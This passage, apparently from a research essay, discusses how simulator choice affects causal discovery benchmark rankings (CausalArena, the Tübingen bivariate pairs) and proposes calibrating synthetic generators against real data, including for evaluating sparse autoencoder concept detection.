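Rankings still depend on the simulator. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared 18 methods on generic random graphs, simulations of named processes such as wildfire smoke entering a home, and simulations built around scientific equations. CauScale, a neural network pretrained for causal discovery, tied for fifth place by F1 on the generic graphs. On the named processes, it tied for twelfth with a control that orders the variables at random. The top of the F1 ranking was more stable. FoundCause, another pretrained method, led on all three types of simulation when methods were given only observational data. Pretrained methods may have an advantage on simulations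 that resemble their training data, so FoundCause might not keep its lead on real data.

The most favourable case for calibration comes from the simplest causal discovery problem, deciding which of two variables causes the other. The Tübingen dataset contains real pairs whose causal direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) tuned a generator until nine methods scored about as well on its synthetic pairs as on the real ones. Because the tuning aimed for similar scores, the paper repeated it with one method left out at a time and compared that method's scores on synthetic and real pairs. It concludes that its generator resembles the Tübingen data more closely than earlier synthetic datasets do. The check is fairly convincing for methods similar to the nine, but a new kind of method might rely on features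 of the data that none of the nine uses.

This approach calibrates a generator to the methods' accuracy, which can only be measured on real examples with known answers. The indirect inference described earlier for SAEs doesn't need known answers, because it fits only results such as reconstruction loss and dead latents. For labelled concepts, an experimenter could also tune a generator until several SAE designs detect planted concepts about as accurately as they detect real ones, then test whether the generator predicts the accuracy of a design left out of the tuning.
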